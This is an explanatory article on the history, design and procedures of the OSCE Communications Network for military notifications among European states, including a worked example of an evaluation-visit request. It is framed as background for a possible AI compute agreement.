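# The OSCE Communications Network: how European states exchange military notifications, and whether an AI compute agreement would need a similar channel

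## What the network is for and how it came about

The OSCE Communications Network is a secure computer network that governments in Europe, North America and Central Asia use to send one another the military information their agreements require them to share. It belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating States and a secretariat in Vienna. According to the OSCE's *Communications Network*, the network links around 150 end-user stations, each a computer with an encryption device, in almost all of the 57 capitals. The secretariat's Conflict Prevention Centre runs it round the clock. Its operators call it CommsNet, and before 1995 it was called the CSCE network.

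States use the OSCE Communications Network to send one another advance notices of military exercises, requests to inspect another country's forces, and yearly inventories of troops and weapons. An international agreement under which states declared or limited the chips and data centres used for AI would involve a similar task, because many governments would have to exchange data regularly and report changes promptly.

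### The agreements behind the messages

The OSCE began as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a series of meetings between the two Cold War alliances and Europe's neutral countries. The Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Chronology* records that the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed the conference's founding text, the Helsinki Final Act, in 1975. By the time it took its present name in 1995, it had permanent offices and had gained many new members through the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. The US State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* lists three agreements whose notifications travel over the network: the Vienna Document, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) and the Open Skies Treaty.

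All OSCE states take part in the Vienna Document, a set of "confidence- and security-building measures" that make armed forces more predictable to their neighbours without necessarily making them smaller. The participating States adopted it in November 1990 and reissued it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. Each state reports its forces, its plans for new weapons and its military budget, gives notice of large exercises, and accepts inspections. The rules on forces and exercises apply to a zone that covers Europe and, since 1992, former Soviet Central Asia, so the United States and Canada report only the forces they keep there.

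The document is politically but not legally binding. Governments have promised one another to comply, but no parliament has ratified it. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, states kept the measures political because they saw them as an evolving process. They still expect one another to honour the commitments as they would legal ones.

The CFE Treaty is legally binding on its parties. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it on 19 November 1990; neutral states did not join. It allowed each of the two groups 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. These limits are of little use unless each side knows what the other holds, so the treaty has what the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center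 (NRRC)* (2012) describes as an extensive protocol on notification and information exchange.

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in Helsinki in March 1992, is also legally binding. Its parties let one another's unarmed observation aircraft fly over their territory, and any party can obtain the recordings. The messages it requires are about these flights. Russia has since left both treaties.

The Vienna Document, a political commitment, took effect much faster than the two legally binding treaties. Governments adopted it on 17 November 1990 and began to apply it on 1 January 1991. The CFE Treaty, finished in the same week, needed ratification and applied provisionally from July 1992. The Open Skies Treaty took almost ten years to take effect, in January 2002, though the US centre that handles such messages was already exchanging data on test flights in 1996.

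### Notifications and annual exchanges

These agreements mostly require states to send two kinds of message. A notification concerns a single thing, such as an exercise, a request or a change. In an annual exchange, each state sends all the others a full set of data on its forces.

The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* required a state planning an exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks to notify all the other states at least 42 days before it began. For landings from the sea and parachute drops, the threshold was 3,000 troops. The notification gave the exercise's name and purpose, the countries involved, the level of command, the dates, and the numbers of troops and weapons taking part. If a government called an exercise without warning its own soldiers, as armies do to test readiness, it could send the notification when the troops started to move.

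By 15 December every year, each state delivered a description of its forces, valid from 1 January, down to the level of the brigade or regiment. For every land unit, it listed the superior command, the location of the headquarters, the peacetime personnel strength and the number of each type of tank, helicopter, armoured vehicle and large gun. It also stated whether the unit was active or mostly empty, which the document defined as manned at 15 per cent of combat strength or less. Plans for new equipment were due on the same date, and military budgets were due two months after the national authorities had approved them.

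Each kind of message depends on the other. Without the yearly inventory, a state learns little from a notice that a division will exercise in March, because it does not know how large the division normally is or where it is normally based. The inventory starts to go out of date on the day it takes effect. States also need to check it, and a request to visit a unit and compare it with the declared figures is itself a notification.

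Annual data and notifications put different demands on a communications channel. The annual data are bulky, but states know months ahead when they are due, so a courier could carry them. Some notifications leave very little time. Under the 1990 rules, a state had 24 hours to answer a request for inspection, and the inspectors could enter its territory 36 hours after the request was sent. A state had 48 hours to answer another state's request to explain unusual troop activity. In both cases, every other participating State was to receive the request and the reply "without delay".

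### Why ordinary diplomacy was not enough

Before 1990, states exchanged military notifications through embassies and foreign ministries. The Helsinki Final Act asked for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and added inspections that states could not refuse. SIPRI notes that diplomatic channels were still the only ones available.

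Those channels suit a message from one government to another, but the new measures required each state to send information to many. Thirty-four states adopted the Vienna Document 1990, and each had to send its annual data to the 33 others, which makes 1,122 deliveries if each is sent separately. A request for inspection also had to reach all 33 governments, at any hour, and someone there had to be able to read it. The CSCE had six working languages: English, French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish.

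The wish for speed also reflected a theory of war. According to Greco's 1993 paper *The Role of the Conflict Prevention Center in the Security System*, the whole system of confidence-building measures rested on the idea that misunderstanding, misperception and missing information can start or feed conflicts. Two alliances faced each other in Europe, and each feared a surprise attack. If one side could mistake an exercise for the start of an offensive, a quick and authoritative explanation was valuable.

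Greco thought the theory fitted few of Europe's conflicts after 1990, which mostly began inside states, and judged the measures "totally useless" in preventing them. This is a serious objection to the Vienna Document as a means of keeping the peace, but a weaker objection to the network, because states that have promised to exchange data need a way to deliver it whether or not the exchange prevents a war. Greco also allowed that the measures could still help between states, which is what governments had designed them for.

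### From the 1989 proposals to measure IX

The confidence-building negotiations that produced the Vienna Document opened in Vienna in March 1989 and ran alongside the separate CFE talks. According to a White House statement by Fitzwater (1989), the president's press secretary, 23 states took part in the CFE talks, all from the two alliances, and 35 took part in the confidence-building talks. The communications network came out of the 35-state talks.

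The fullest account of the network's origin is Vetschera (2002), in *Ten Years of the Conflict Prevention Centre*, written by a former member of the Centre's staff. Every bloc in the negotiation had asked for a communications system before the Berlin Wall fell. On 9 March 1989 the Western states proposed a package of measures, the eleventh of which was to develop means of communication in addition to diplomatic channels. On the same day four Warsaw Pact members, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary, proposed a special communications system that states could use to clear up situations that caused "doubts or apprehensions". Romania supported the idea in its own proposal on 22 March, and the neutral and non-aligned states did so on 12 July.

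The four Warsaw Pact states also wanted a permanent centre for reducing the risk of war and preventing surprise attack. According to Greco, most countries considered this premature or unrealistic. When the idea returned in 1990, the United States and Britain worried that a strong CSCE institution would dilute NATO's role, and they wanted to confine the centre to supervising the confidence-building measures. A shared communications system was much easier to accept because it committed governments to keeping a line open without giving anybody in Vienna authority over them.

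The wording became firmer as the talks went on. In June 1989 the Western states expanded their proposed measure to require each country to name a point of contact able to receive messages, "preferably" 24 hours a day. Their text of 18 May 1990 set out several options for a network. It also contained procedures for discussing unusual military activities and reporting hazardous incidents, which would give the network urgent messages to carry. France included these ideas in a full draft of the Vienna Document 1990 on 8 June, and the final text kept them without major changes.

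There they became measure IX, "Communications". The participating States agreed to set up a network of direct communications between their capitals for messages about agreed measures, to complement diplomatic channels. Each state had to designate its point of contact by 15 April 1991. The measure dropped the word "preferably", so the contact had to be able to send and receive messages at any hour. A message over the network counted as an official communication of the state that sent it. The receiving state could reject a message unrelated to an agreed measure by informing the other states, but states could agree among themselves to use the network for other purposes.

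Measure IX left some messages on the diplomatic circuit. The same document still required states to notify their exercises "in writing through diplomatic channels". It listed the network as the preferred route for questions about unusual activities, for hazardous incidents, and for messages on compliance and verification, including inspections. Exercises were notified 42 days ahead, so a note through an embassy was fast enough. The negotiators reserved the network mainly for messages due within a day or two.

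Vetschera traces the concept to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and to the similar lines that later joined Moscow with Paris and London. He calls the CSCE network a "multilateral application of a practice previously established on a bilateral basis". This is right about the form, since both connect capitals directly and bypass the embassies. But a hotline is for leaders in an emergency and may go unused for years, while measure IX was written for officials with routine obligations. In daily use, the network was more like the link between the US and Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had carried treaty notifications between the two governments since 1988.

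Some governments also wanted a hotline for emergencies. In May 1991 the American and German foreign ministers, James Baker and Hans-Dietrich Genscher, jointly recommended that the CSCE use the communications facilities of the new Conflict Prevention Centre for emergency contacts between capitals. SIPRI reports that NATO did not explicitly support the suggestion. The CSCE foreign ministers, meeting in Berlin on 19 and 20 June, still decided that the network, which did not yet exist, would be the preferred channel for all communications under their new emergency procedure. The Los Angeles Times' *35 Nations Agree on Program for Security Emergencies* reported that the ministers had approved a "hot line".

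On 27 June 1991, two days after Croatia and Slovenia declared independence, Austria invoked the Vienna Document's procedure over the movements of the Yugoslav army. Yugoslavia answered within the 48 hours allowed. Austria found the answer unsatisfactory and asked for a meeting of all the states, which took place in Vienna on 1 July. This was four months before the network began operating. Older channels could evidently carry an urgent exchange when few governments were asking questions, and the problem was Yugoslavia's conduct, which a faster line would not have changed. The case for the network was therefore stronger for regular traffic among many states than for the single urgent message people associate with a hotline.

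### Installation and the question of the date

An annex to the Vienna Document 1990 set out the intended design. Messages would travel over public data networks using X.25, a standard of the time for sending data in small blocks. A single central switch would store each message and forward it to the capitals, which would need only an ordinary PC-compatible computer. Address codes would keep messages private, and the system was to protect them against alteration. The annex included the sentence "No encryption is required" without giving a reason, whereas today's stations encrypt everything they send. The original choice is surprising, given that many of the same governments, as Greco reports, blocked a planned yearbook of the exchanged data because they considered the figures highly confidential.

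The CSCE needed someone to build and run the network. The supplementary document to the Charter of Paris, the summit declaration of November 1990, had given overall responsibility for it to the Conflict Prevention Centre's Consultative Committee, on which every state had a seat. But the Centre, which opened in Vienna in March 1991, employed a director, two seconded officers and four local staff. Vetschera recalls that it met its duty to be available around the clock by having the officer on duty carry a mobile phone. A staff of seven could hardly have operated an international data network as well.

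The Netherlands took responsibility for setting up and managing the network. Cap Gemini Sogeti, a French computer-services group, and the American manufacturer Hewlett-Packard installed it. CBR's trade-press report *CSCE Gets Network from Cap Gemini Sogeti and H-P* (6 November 1991) gave the price as $1.35 million for a network to connect the 38 CSCE countries, or about $35,500 a country. The central computer stood in the Dutch Foreign Ministry and automatically relayed each message to all its intended recipients. In July 2001 the Netherlands stopped hosting the network, and the central server moved to Vienna.

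The figure of 38 fits the membership at the time. Albania became the 35th participating State on 19 June, according to NATO, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined in September.

The OSCE now states that the Netherlands established the network in 1992, a year later than the trade report implies, but the evidence for 1991 is strong. Greco dates the start of operations to 1 November 1991, and SIPRI also gives that month. The US State Department records that its risk-reduction centre became a node of the CSCE network in November 1991. A Swiss diplomatic notice, Dodis' *Première réunion annuelle d'évaluation de l'application des MDCS* (1991), shows that states discussed the network in detail at a review meeting in Vienna on 11 to 13 November. The notice has an attached unofficial status report on the system, dated 13 November.

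The OSCE does not explain why it dates the network to 1992. It may have confused two editions of the Vienna Document. Another OSCE page, *Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures produces Vienna Document 1990*, credits the 1992 edition with introducing the communications network, the contact points for hazardous incidents and the emergency meetings, but all three are already in the 1990 text. The date may instead refer to when the network came into wider use, since an experiment with the automatic exchange of military data began only in mid-December 1992, around the deadline for that year's annual exchange. On the available evidence, the Dutch-run system started in November 1991, and 1992 is at best the year it came into wider use.

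The network was far from complete at the start. By the end of 1992, 27 of the 53 participating States were connected. Greco counted 31 connected countries in June 1993, and SIPRI lists 32 foreign ministries and three CSCE institutions for that year. Part of the gap came from new participating States, many of them former Soviet republics with little money and no experience of these procedures. NATO countries, chiefly Britain and the United States, planned to supply them with equipment and training. Other governments preferred to keep using bilateral channels, mainly their embassies. Some small countries that had promised to connect announced that they no longer intended to.

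SIPRI notes that all the militarily significant states, which had the most to report, had joined by then. That was most of what mattered for preventing a surprise attack. Partial coverage was less satisfactory for an agreement that requires messages to reach every participant, because a state that notified an inspection over the network still had to find another way to tell the capitals without a station. By the mid-1990s the participating States had come to regard the network as an integral part of the Vienna Document system, and a government could no longer just declare that it did not want to be connected.

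## Stations, encryption and servers

The network now reaches nearly every government in the OSCE and averages between two and three end-user stations per country. According to the OSCE, these stations are in foreign and defence ministries, military agencies that handle inspections, and ministries and agencies that deal with cybersecurity.

### The route of a message

When a defence ministry has to notify the other participating States of an exercise, an official fills in a fixed template on the station's PC and addresses it to the recipients. An encryption device scrambles the message before it leaves the building. The message then travels over the ordinary internet to the OSCE's servers in a secure location in Vienna. The servers send copies to the recipients' stations, where another encryption device decrypts each copy.

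Anyone tapping the line could see that the ministry was exchanging data with Vienna, and roughly how much, but could not read the messages. The OSCE's overview page does not give the make of the encryption device, the encryption method or who issues the keys, so an outsider cannot judge how strong the protection is.

Every message passes through Vienna, even one from Paris to Brussels. In this respect the network still follows the 1990 design.

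The OSCE had three applications made for the network:

- One carries formal messages between states, under the arms control agreements and the OSCE's cybersecurity measures.
- Another takes in the yearly data on each state's armed forces.
- The third lets users analyse all the information and notifications exchanged since the network began.

In *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, Lachowski (2004) put the traffic at some 250,000 delivered messages a year, or nearly 700 a day. This figure probably counts every copy, so one notification sent to all of the roughly 46 other states connected at the time would add about 46 to the total.

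### The move to Vienna and the internet

The first stations used the X.25 standard. In May 1998 the participating States began to revise the technical requirements in the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body that decides on military matters by consensus. Under the OSCE's *Decision No. 3/98* (1998), the network was to use common, officially recognised standards. In principle, this spares governments from depending on one supplier's equipment.

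The network needed a larger change before 2000, because many older computers stored years as two digits and might have failed when the date rolled over. According to Lachowski, the 1999 upgrade replaced the hardware, operating systems and communications software at every station and at the central mail server. By the annual review meeting in 2000, 34 states, the OSCE and NATO had new stations. Twelve countries had not yet ordered theirs, and several had no connection at all. Some governments found a station too expensive, and some could not get a reliable line. States had earlier considered using satellite links and hiring private firms to make the connections.

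A second phase was meant to solve these problems. In June 2000 the Forum asked technical experts to design a network that all participating States could join. It had to work with the stations and notification software that states already owned, centralize administration, and protect the privacy and integrity of messages. The plan also included round-the-clock connections at a lower cost.

The Netherlands withdrew before this work was finished. The OSCE's *Decision No 3/01* (2001), dated 20 June, recorded the Dutch intention to stop running the central mail server on 1 July. The Forum thanked the Dutch Foreign Ministry for ten years of work and set up a back-up procedure. Lachowski reports that the server moved to Vienna in early September and that operations resumed on 1 October. Vienna was a natural choice because the Conflict Prevention Centre and the national delegations were already there.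 Neither Lachowski nor the OSCE's overview explains why the Dutch stopped running the server.

This is a documented interruption of the whole network, but its length is uncertain. Based on Lachowski's dates, it could have lasted three months, from the end of Dutch hosting to the restart, or a shorter time around the move in September.

Sources also disagree about when the network switched to the internet. Kurz (2003), in *The Forum for Security Co-operation*, wrote that it received internet-based technology during 2002, after lengthy negotiations among the states' communications experts. According to Lachowski, the states signed a contract in the autumn of 2002 and completed the upgrade in 2003. The later date is more convincing because on 20 November 2002 the Forum was still extending the back-up procedure and calling for the modernisation to be completed "within the shortest possible timeframe"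 (OSCE, *Decision No. 14/02*, 2002). Kurz was probably describing a change still under way.

When Kurz wrote, only about two thirds of the 55 participating States, or roughly 37, had a connection. Kurz hoped the new technology would persuade others to join. By the end of 2003, 47 states were taking part. Lachowski attributes the rise to lower communication costs, which is plausible because governments had complained about cost three years earlier.

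The new system also cut the average delivery time to 30 seconds. Distributing a message to all the connected states had previously taken up to 30 minutes. Comparing these figures slightly overstates the improvement, because one is an average and the other a maximum. Speed also mattered less than coverage. A half-hour delay was tolerable when a state had 24 hours to answer an inspection request, but states without a station could not receive the message over the network at all.

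The encryption devices probably arrived with the internet connection, since sending military data over the open internet without encryption would have been hard to justify. The 1990 design required no encryption, and Lachowski notes that the second phase was supposed to include finding suitable security mechanisms as well as new means of communication.

The Forum decided to update the network in 2004, according to the OSCE's annual report for that year. The network was still in service in 2026. In *Counting weapons, building peace*, published for a security conference that June, the OSCE secretariat described it as a secure channel through which governments exchange information and clarify their intentions.

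### What a central server makes easier

The main advantage of a central server is that the sender needs to transmit only one copy. If each of today's 57 participating States sent its annual data separately to all the others, that would take 3,192 transmissions. A central server reduces this to 57 uploads and makes the copies itself.

Secure connections are also much easier to manage when each station links only to Vienna. Linking 150 stations directly to one another would take 150 × 149 ÷ 2 = 11,175 encrypted connections, instead of 150. When a ministry adds a station, technicians set up one new connection and change nothing at the other stations. This matters because the OSCE's membership grew quickly and its members have very different technical resources.

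A central server can also keep one archive for everybody. If two governments disagree about whether a notification was on time, they can check the same record instead of comparing their own ministries' files. The archive also helps with routine supervision. According to the OSCE's *Confidence- and security-building*, the Conflict Prevention Centre reports monthly, quarterly and annually on how states carry out the agreed measures. It produces these reports with the Information Management and Reporting System (iMARS), a web application that runs on the network and draws on a database of the information states have exchanged. iMARS appears to be the third application listed above.

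A central server also makes software easier to maintain, because the OSCE can change a web application once and every user gets the new version. Programs on the stations themselves still need more work. The duties in OSCE's *Network Management Officer* (2019), a job advertisement, include helping users install software and updates by telephone, by taking remote control of their computers or, if necessary, by travelling to them. New hardware takes even longer. Twelve countries had not ordered their stations by 2000, and a central server does little to speed up national purchasing.

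### What depends on Vienna

With this design, a fault at the centre affects every connected state. In 2001, one government's decision to stop hosting a server left all the connected states in need of a back-up. The Forum extended the back-up procedure in November 2002 because the contract for the central mail server's communications services was due to expire on 31 December.

The OSCE now describes several servers but only one location. A fire, power cut or broken internet connection there could cut off every capital, unless the OSCE has a backup site it does not mention. Governments could still send messages through their embassies, but more slowly. The delay would matter most for inspections, where a one-day outage could use up all the time a state has to answer a request.

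States also have to trust the country that hosts the server. For ten years, messages from Moscow and other capitals outside NATO went through a computer in the foreign ministry of the Netherlands, a NATO member. Dutch technicians could presumably have read them unless the sending government added its own encryption. Russia still joined the network early. It may have had little to lose, since most of this information was going to the Netherlands anyway. Austria, the present host, belongs to no military alliance, and staff of an international secretariat run the servers. That makes the arrangement easier for both sides to accept, although the equipment still depends on Austria's power supply, telecommunications and police.

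A small team runs the network. OSCE's *Conflict Prevention Centre* puts the Centre's staff at about 60 and places the network in the unit that supports the Forum. The team monitors traffic, works on security and supervises outside contractors. According to OSCE's *Senior Communications Network Officer* (2019), the team's head oversees the major contracts on behalf of all the delegations. The states therefore trust some private companies as well as the secretariat. Only nationals of participating States can apply for these posts, and nobody can hold one for more than seven years. This rotation keeps any one person from controlling the system indefinitely, but it also means that a fair number of people learn how the system works over the years.

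### Whether the servers can read the messages

The OSCE's statement that the devices encrypt all communication "to and from Vienna" could describe either of two arrangements. In the simpler one, messages are encrypted only between a station and the server. The server decrypts each message when it arrives and encrypts it again for every recipient, so the text is readable on the server. The other is end-to-end encryption, in which the sender encrypts the contents so that only the recipients can decrypt them. The server can then read a message's destination but not its contents.

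The OSCE's wording fits the simpler arrangement better, and so do the skills listed in the 2019 advertisement, which include virtual private networks, Cisco firewalls and Microsoft's Exchange Server. A virtual private network is an encrypted connection between two points, and Exchange is a standard office email system that normally handles mail in readable form. The list is only weak evidence because it does not show how the parts work together.

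The reporting system, iMARS, is better evidence, because its database needs readable figures to count inspections or compare the size of armed forces. The Conflict Prevention Centre can therefore read at least the information that goes into iMARS. Public sources do not settle whether the servers can read everything. The Centre may receive the iMARS data as one of the addressees, and a message between two governments could carry a further layer of encryption.

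Whether the operator can read the messages matters little for the annual exchange. Each state sends its data to all the others, including its rivals, so a technician in Vienna who read the data would learn nothing that 57 governments did not already have. The encryption mainly has to keep out outsiders. Secrecy from the operator matters more for messages that only some states receive, such as notifications that go only to the parties to the CFE Treaty or the Open Skies Treaty.

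Tampering with messages could do more harm than reading them. Someone in control of the servers might change the date in an inspection request or delay the request by a day, and the receiving state would then seem to have broken its word. Encrypting the line to Vienna does not prevent this, because the tampering would happen at the server. A digital signature, which is a code that only the sender can produce and every recipient can check, would reveal any alteration but not a delay. To detect a delay, the sender needs a receipt from the other capital. The Forum asked for message integrity in its requirements of June 2000, but Lachowski does not describe how the engineers provided it.

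The stations are another weak point. Technicians who can take remote control of a user's computer could abuse that access to read a message before the device encrypts it or after the device decrypts it. The OSCE's advertisement does not mention whether the user has to approve each session. It also asks for knowledge of Windows XP, as did an earlier one, OSCE's *Network Management Officer* (2017), although Microsoft had ended general support for that system in 2014. The list may have been out of date. But if some ministries were still using XP, their stations lacked routine security fixes and were probably easier to attack than the encrypted line. A government can limit the damage by keeping the station separate from its other computers, so that an intruder finds only messages exchanged over the network.

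## How a notification is written, sent and answered

Besides receiving a notification over a secure connection, officials in 57 countries have to understand it and know how soon they must answer. The participating States met most of these needs with formats, which are agreed templates with fixed numbered fields, and a few rules for using them. The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1992* (1992) sets out these rules in a short chapter on communications and two annexes.

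### The 1992 rules and what became of them

The negotiators kept the 1990 requirement for a contact point on duty at all hours, and a state must tell the others in advance if its contact changes. Time zones alone make round-the-clock cover necessary. In winter, 9 a.m. in Tashkent is 11 p.m. the previous day in Washington.

Wherever possible, states send messages in formats with headings in all six working languages. The stated aim was to make a message understandable at once by "reducing the language element to a minimum". The sender can use any of the six languages for free text within a format and for messages that do not suit a format. A chairman's statement attached to the document also commits senders to adding a translation where the recipient needs one to understand a message quickly. Each state had named at least two languages in which it would prefer to receive these translations.

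The negotiators wrote twice that these practical rules did not change the use of the six languages elsewhere in the CSCE. Some governments probably worried that the habit of writing in English on the network would spread to CSCE meetings.

A message sent over the network counts as an official communication, so governments do not have to follow it with a signed note through an embassy. Its official status also means that a government cannot easily dismiss an inconvenient message later as a draft or a technician's mistake.

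States may reject unrelated messages. This right, also carried over from 1990, helps keep propaganda and general diplomatic quarrels off the network. A state that rejects a message must inform all the others, which makes it awkward to reject a legitimate request. The document names nobody to settle disputes over whether a message was relevant. States may also ask for clarification of a message they are unsure about, but the document sets no deadline in hours for the answer.

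There is good evidence that several of these rules still apply. The OSCE describes the network as accessible around the clock, and states still use formats for their notifications. On 30 May 2012 the Forum for Security Co-operation adopted a new set of notification formats in a one-sentence decision, OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 Notification Formats* (2012). The templates are in a separate document. The new formats were for use with OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, which was by then at least five months old, so states presumably kept using the older formats until then.

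The rights to reject a message and to ask for clarification are less certain to have survived in their 1992 wording. The 1999 edition of the Vienna Document no longer had a chapter on communications. None of the twelve chapters listed in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006), an instruction to the American armed forces, has that title. The OSCE now refers readers to a 1999 Forum decision for the network's role and mandate, so the rules may have moved there. The right to clarification is more likely to have survived, because the 1992 document also included a version of it in the chapter on compliance and verification, a chapter that the 1999 edition kept.

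### How the United States handles its messages

The US State Department's watch centre sends and receives treaty messages for the whole government. The department has described the procedure the centre used in about 2010, which covered messages under bilateral treaties as well as those on the OSCE's network.

An outgoing notification starts as a draft in the agency that deals with the subject. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make the State Department responsible for the Vienna Document's chapter on risk reduction, which includes questions about unusual military activities. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency carries out inspections and evaluation visits, so it presumably drafts the requests for them. The headquarters of the armed services supply photographs and technical data when the United States brings a new type of weapon to Europe. The 2006 guidance added a table showing who is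 responsible for each notification and introduced a web-based Pentagon system for arms control information, so a draft may have passed through national software before it reached the OSCE's.

The agency then sends the draft to the watch centre, usually electronically. A watch officer proofreads it and checks that it follows the right format and meets the treaty's provisions and any technical requirements. Other staff review it before the centre releases it. Even a form with a handful of fields gets two rounds of checking because the message commits the government. If an official mistypes a coordinate in an inspection request, for example, the inspectors have asked to see the wrong place.

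After clearance, the centre sends the notification within a time window set by the treaty, the drafting agency or both. A treaty deadline is usually the latest time a state can send a notification. The agency may also have reasons not to send it early. For example, giving more notice of an inspection than required gives the other side longer to prepare.

The watch officers receive a large volume of messages, so they first rank them by how soon somebody must act on them and how sensitive they are for military operations. They then translate each message into English and distribute it through the State Department's message system and networks shared between agencies. If a message cannot wait for this, an officer telephones the military and intelligence agencies concerned, on a secure line if necessary, before a written version is ready.

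The centre works around the clock in three eight-hour shifts. A treaty requires it to have an officer qualified in Russian on duty at all times, and most of its foreign-language notifications are in Russian. The State Department mentions no similar requirement for French, German, Italian or Spanish, the other foreign languages a message on the network might use.

American notifications always go out in English, and recipients are responsible for translating them. This follows the 1992 rule that the sender chooses the language, but it is hard to reconcile with the chairman's statement, under which the sender adds a translation where the recipient needs one. The United States could argue that the formats leave little to translate. Still, dozens of recipients may each translate a message that the sender could have translated once. One advantage is that the American government has approved only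 the English text, so there is no second official version that might differ from it.

Few governments can staff a translation desk around the clock. In a small foreign ministry, the officer on duty may handle every kind of emergency and may see a particular form only a few times a year. Formats probably help that officer more than they help the US government, because the officer can tell from each field's heading what the entry means.

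### Why fixed fields are easier to translate

The sender and recipient of a formatted notification already know what each field is for. If field 4 always contains the mode of transport, a computer can find the number 4 and show the heading in the reader's language without analysing a sentence. The entry itself may also need little or no translation.

Under the 1992 rules, for example, an inspection request must give the location of the area as geographical coordinates, which are the same in every language. It must also state whether the inspectors will work from the ground, from the air or both, and whether they will use an aeroplane, a helicopter or both. A computer can translate these entries from a short list. Names of people and places are slightly harder, because Russian uses a different alphabet and a name may have more than one spelling in Latin letters. The reasons for the request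 are the hardest to translate, because the inspecting state writes them in its own words.

Technical data on a new weapon need even less translation. For a new type of battle tank, states using the 1992 document give the calibre of the main gun, the weight and the width of the tracks in centimetres, and answer "yes" or "no" on night vision, additional armour, floating and snorkelling equipment. Apart from the tank's name, a reader needs to understand little more than the headings.

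By contrast, a question about unusual military activity is mostly prose. The asking state must explain what worries it and, as far as it can, describe the type and location of the activity. The reply must answer the questions and add anything else that might clarify matters. Formats therefore help least with these messages, even though misunderstanding them would be the most dangerous. The negotiators could not have avoided this, because nobody can list in advance every reason one state might become alarmed about another.

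The US State Department reports that standard wording and structure allow computers to translate notifications, but only "in some cases", and that its watch officers use translation software as an aid. Such software has improved greatly since the department wrote this, so prose in a foreign language is now less of an obstacle.

Formats also make omissions easy to see, which better translation would not do. If a diplomat's letter about an exercise leaves out the number of troops, the reader may not notice, but in a format the same omission leaves an empty field. Every state also answers the same questions in the same order, so an analyst can compare notifications across years and countries.

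These benefits do not depend on the network. The 1992 document required every state to send the others a calendar of the following year's large exercises by 15 November. The calendar followed a ten-item model, but states sent it through diplomatic channels. States also had to supply photographs of each type of weapon from the side, front and top, which did not fit into fields. The Joint Chiefs of Staff record that the United States delivered its updated data and digital photographs on a CD-ROM in December 2002. A group of states could agree on formats first and choose the means of delivery later.

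### The Integrated Notification Application

The network has its own software for formal messages between states, very probably the OSCE's Integrated Notification Application (INA), since the name and function match. In a tender notice, the OSCE (2016) invited companies to apply for a contract to support the INA, expected to last five years.

Officials can use this one program for messages under different agreements, which is presumably why its name includes "integrated". The program also lets every state use the same version of a format, which was harder to ensure when states had their own notification software.

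The tender notice and the OSCE's overview of the network do not describe how INA handles an individual message. It may block forms with empty fields, calculate reply deadlines or translate standard entries. If it does check forms, it has taken over part of the work that American watch officers did by eye. A program can detect a missing date, but it cannot detect that an official meant a different brigade from the one entered.

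The tender also shows that the formats have a running cost, because someone has to maintain the software for as long as states use it. Agreeing on the fields had taken only diplomats' time.

### A request for an evaluation visit

In the 1992 edition, an evaluation visit is a visit to check a unit against its declared figures. Suppose Sweden wants to visit a Spanish tank brigade and sends its request at nine in the morning on Thursday 4 June. The rules require five days' notice, so the visitors can arrive on Tuesday 9 June. The official in Stockholm fills in the form in English because Swedish is not one of the six working languages. The official in Madrid reads the headings in Spanish.

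The 1992 document specifies five items for the request. The entries below are invented.

| Item in the request | Sweden's entry | What Spain does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Formation or unit to visit | 7th Tank Brigade | Finds the brigade in its own annual data |
| Proposed date of the visit | Wednesday 10 June | Checks whether the brigade will be at its base and available |
| Preferred point of entry, with date and estimated time of arrival | Madrid airport, Tuesday 9 June, 15:00 | Confirms this airport or names another near the brigade |
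| Transport to and from the point of entry and the unit | Scheduled flight, then a Spanish vehicle | Arranges a vehicle and an escort |
| Names and ranks of the team, with visa details if needed | A colonel and a major | Issues any visas and informs the brigade |

Sweden does not have to give a reason for requesting an evaluation visit, which is a routine check on declared data and does not imply that anything is wrong. A request for an inspection must include reasons, because inspections are for cases in which one state doubts that another is complying. The reasons are the hardest field to translate, but the inspected state cannot use a dispute about them to prevent or delay the inspection.

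Spain must reply within 48 hours of receipt, by nine on Saturday morning. A ministry that closed for the weekend on Friday afternoon could easily miss the deadline, so the rule only works if somebody is on duty at the contact point.

In the simplest case, Spain replies that the brigade will be available at its usual base on the proposed date. It confirms the point of entry and, if necessary, gives a time and place for the team to assemble. If the brigade is at its base but cannot receive visitors, Spain can decline, giving the reason and the number of days the brigade will be unavailable. A state may do this no more than five times a year, for no more than 30 days in total.

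If the brigade is away from its base, Spain must explain why and for how long, and it may offer a visit to the brigade's current location. If Spain does not offer one, the Swedish team can still visit the empty base or cancel the visit. A visit that does not take place does not count towards the number Spain has to accept.

A request to visit troops stationed abroad involves another step. If Sweden wanted to visit an American unit in Germany, it would address the request to Germany and send it to the United States at the same time. Germany would consult the United States before replying, and would specify in its reply any German duties that it had agreed to leave to the Americans.

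Every other participating State must receive both the request and the reply "without delay". These copies matter because visits are limited. Each year, a state has to accept one visit for every 60 units it declares, rounded up, with a maximum of 15. If Spain declared 130 units, it would have to accept three visits, with no more than one from any single state. After the third visit, it could refuse any more until January. Other states can see from the copies how many visits remain and which units have already been chosen, which gives them a reason to ask early in the year.

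The same copies make the exceptions harder to misuse. If Spain kept declaring its brigades unavailable, all the other states would receive each refusal and could count how many times it had refused and for how many days.

In 1992 the visiting team could have two members and an interpreter, and could stay for up to 12 hours within one working day. The commander or a deputy briefs the team at headquarters, and the visitors then see the brigade's soldiers and major weapons in their normal locations. Afterwards Sweden writes a report and sends it to all the participating States. One visit thus produces at least three messages for everybody: the request, the reply and the report.

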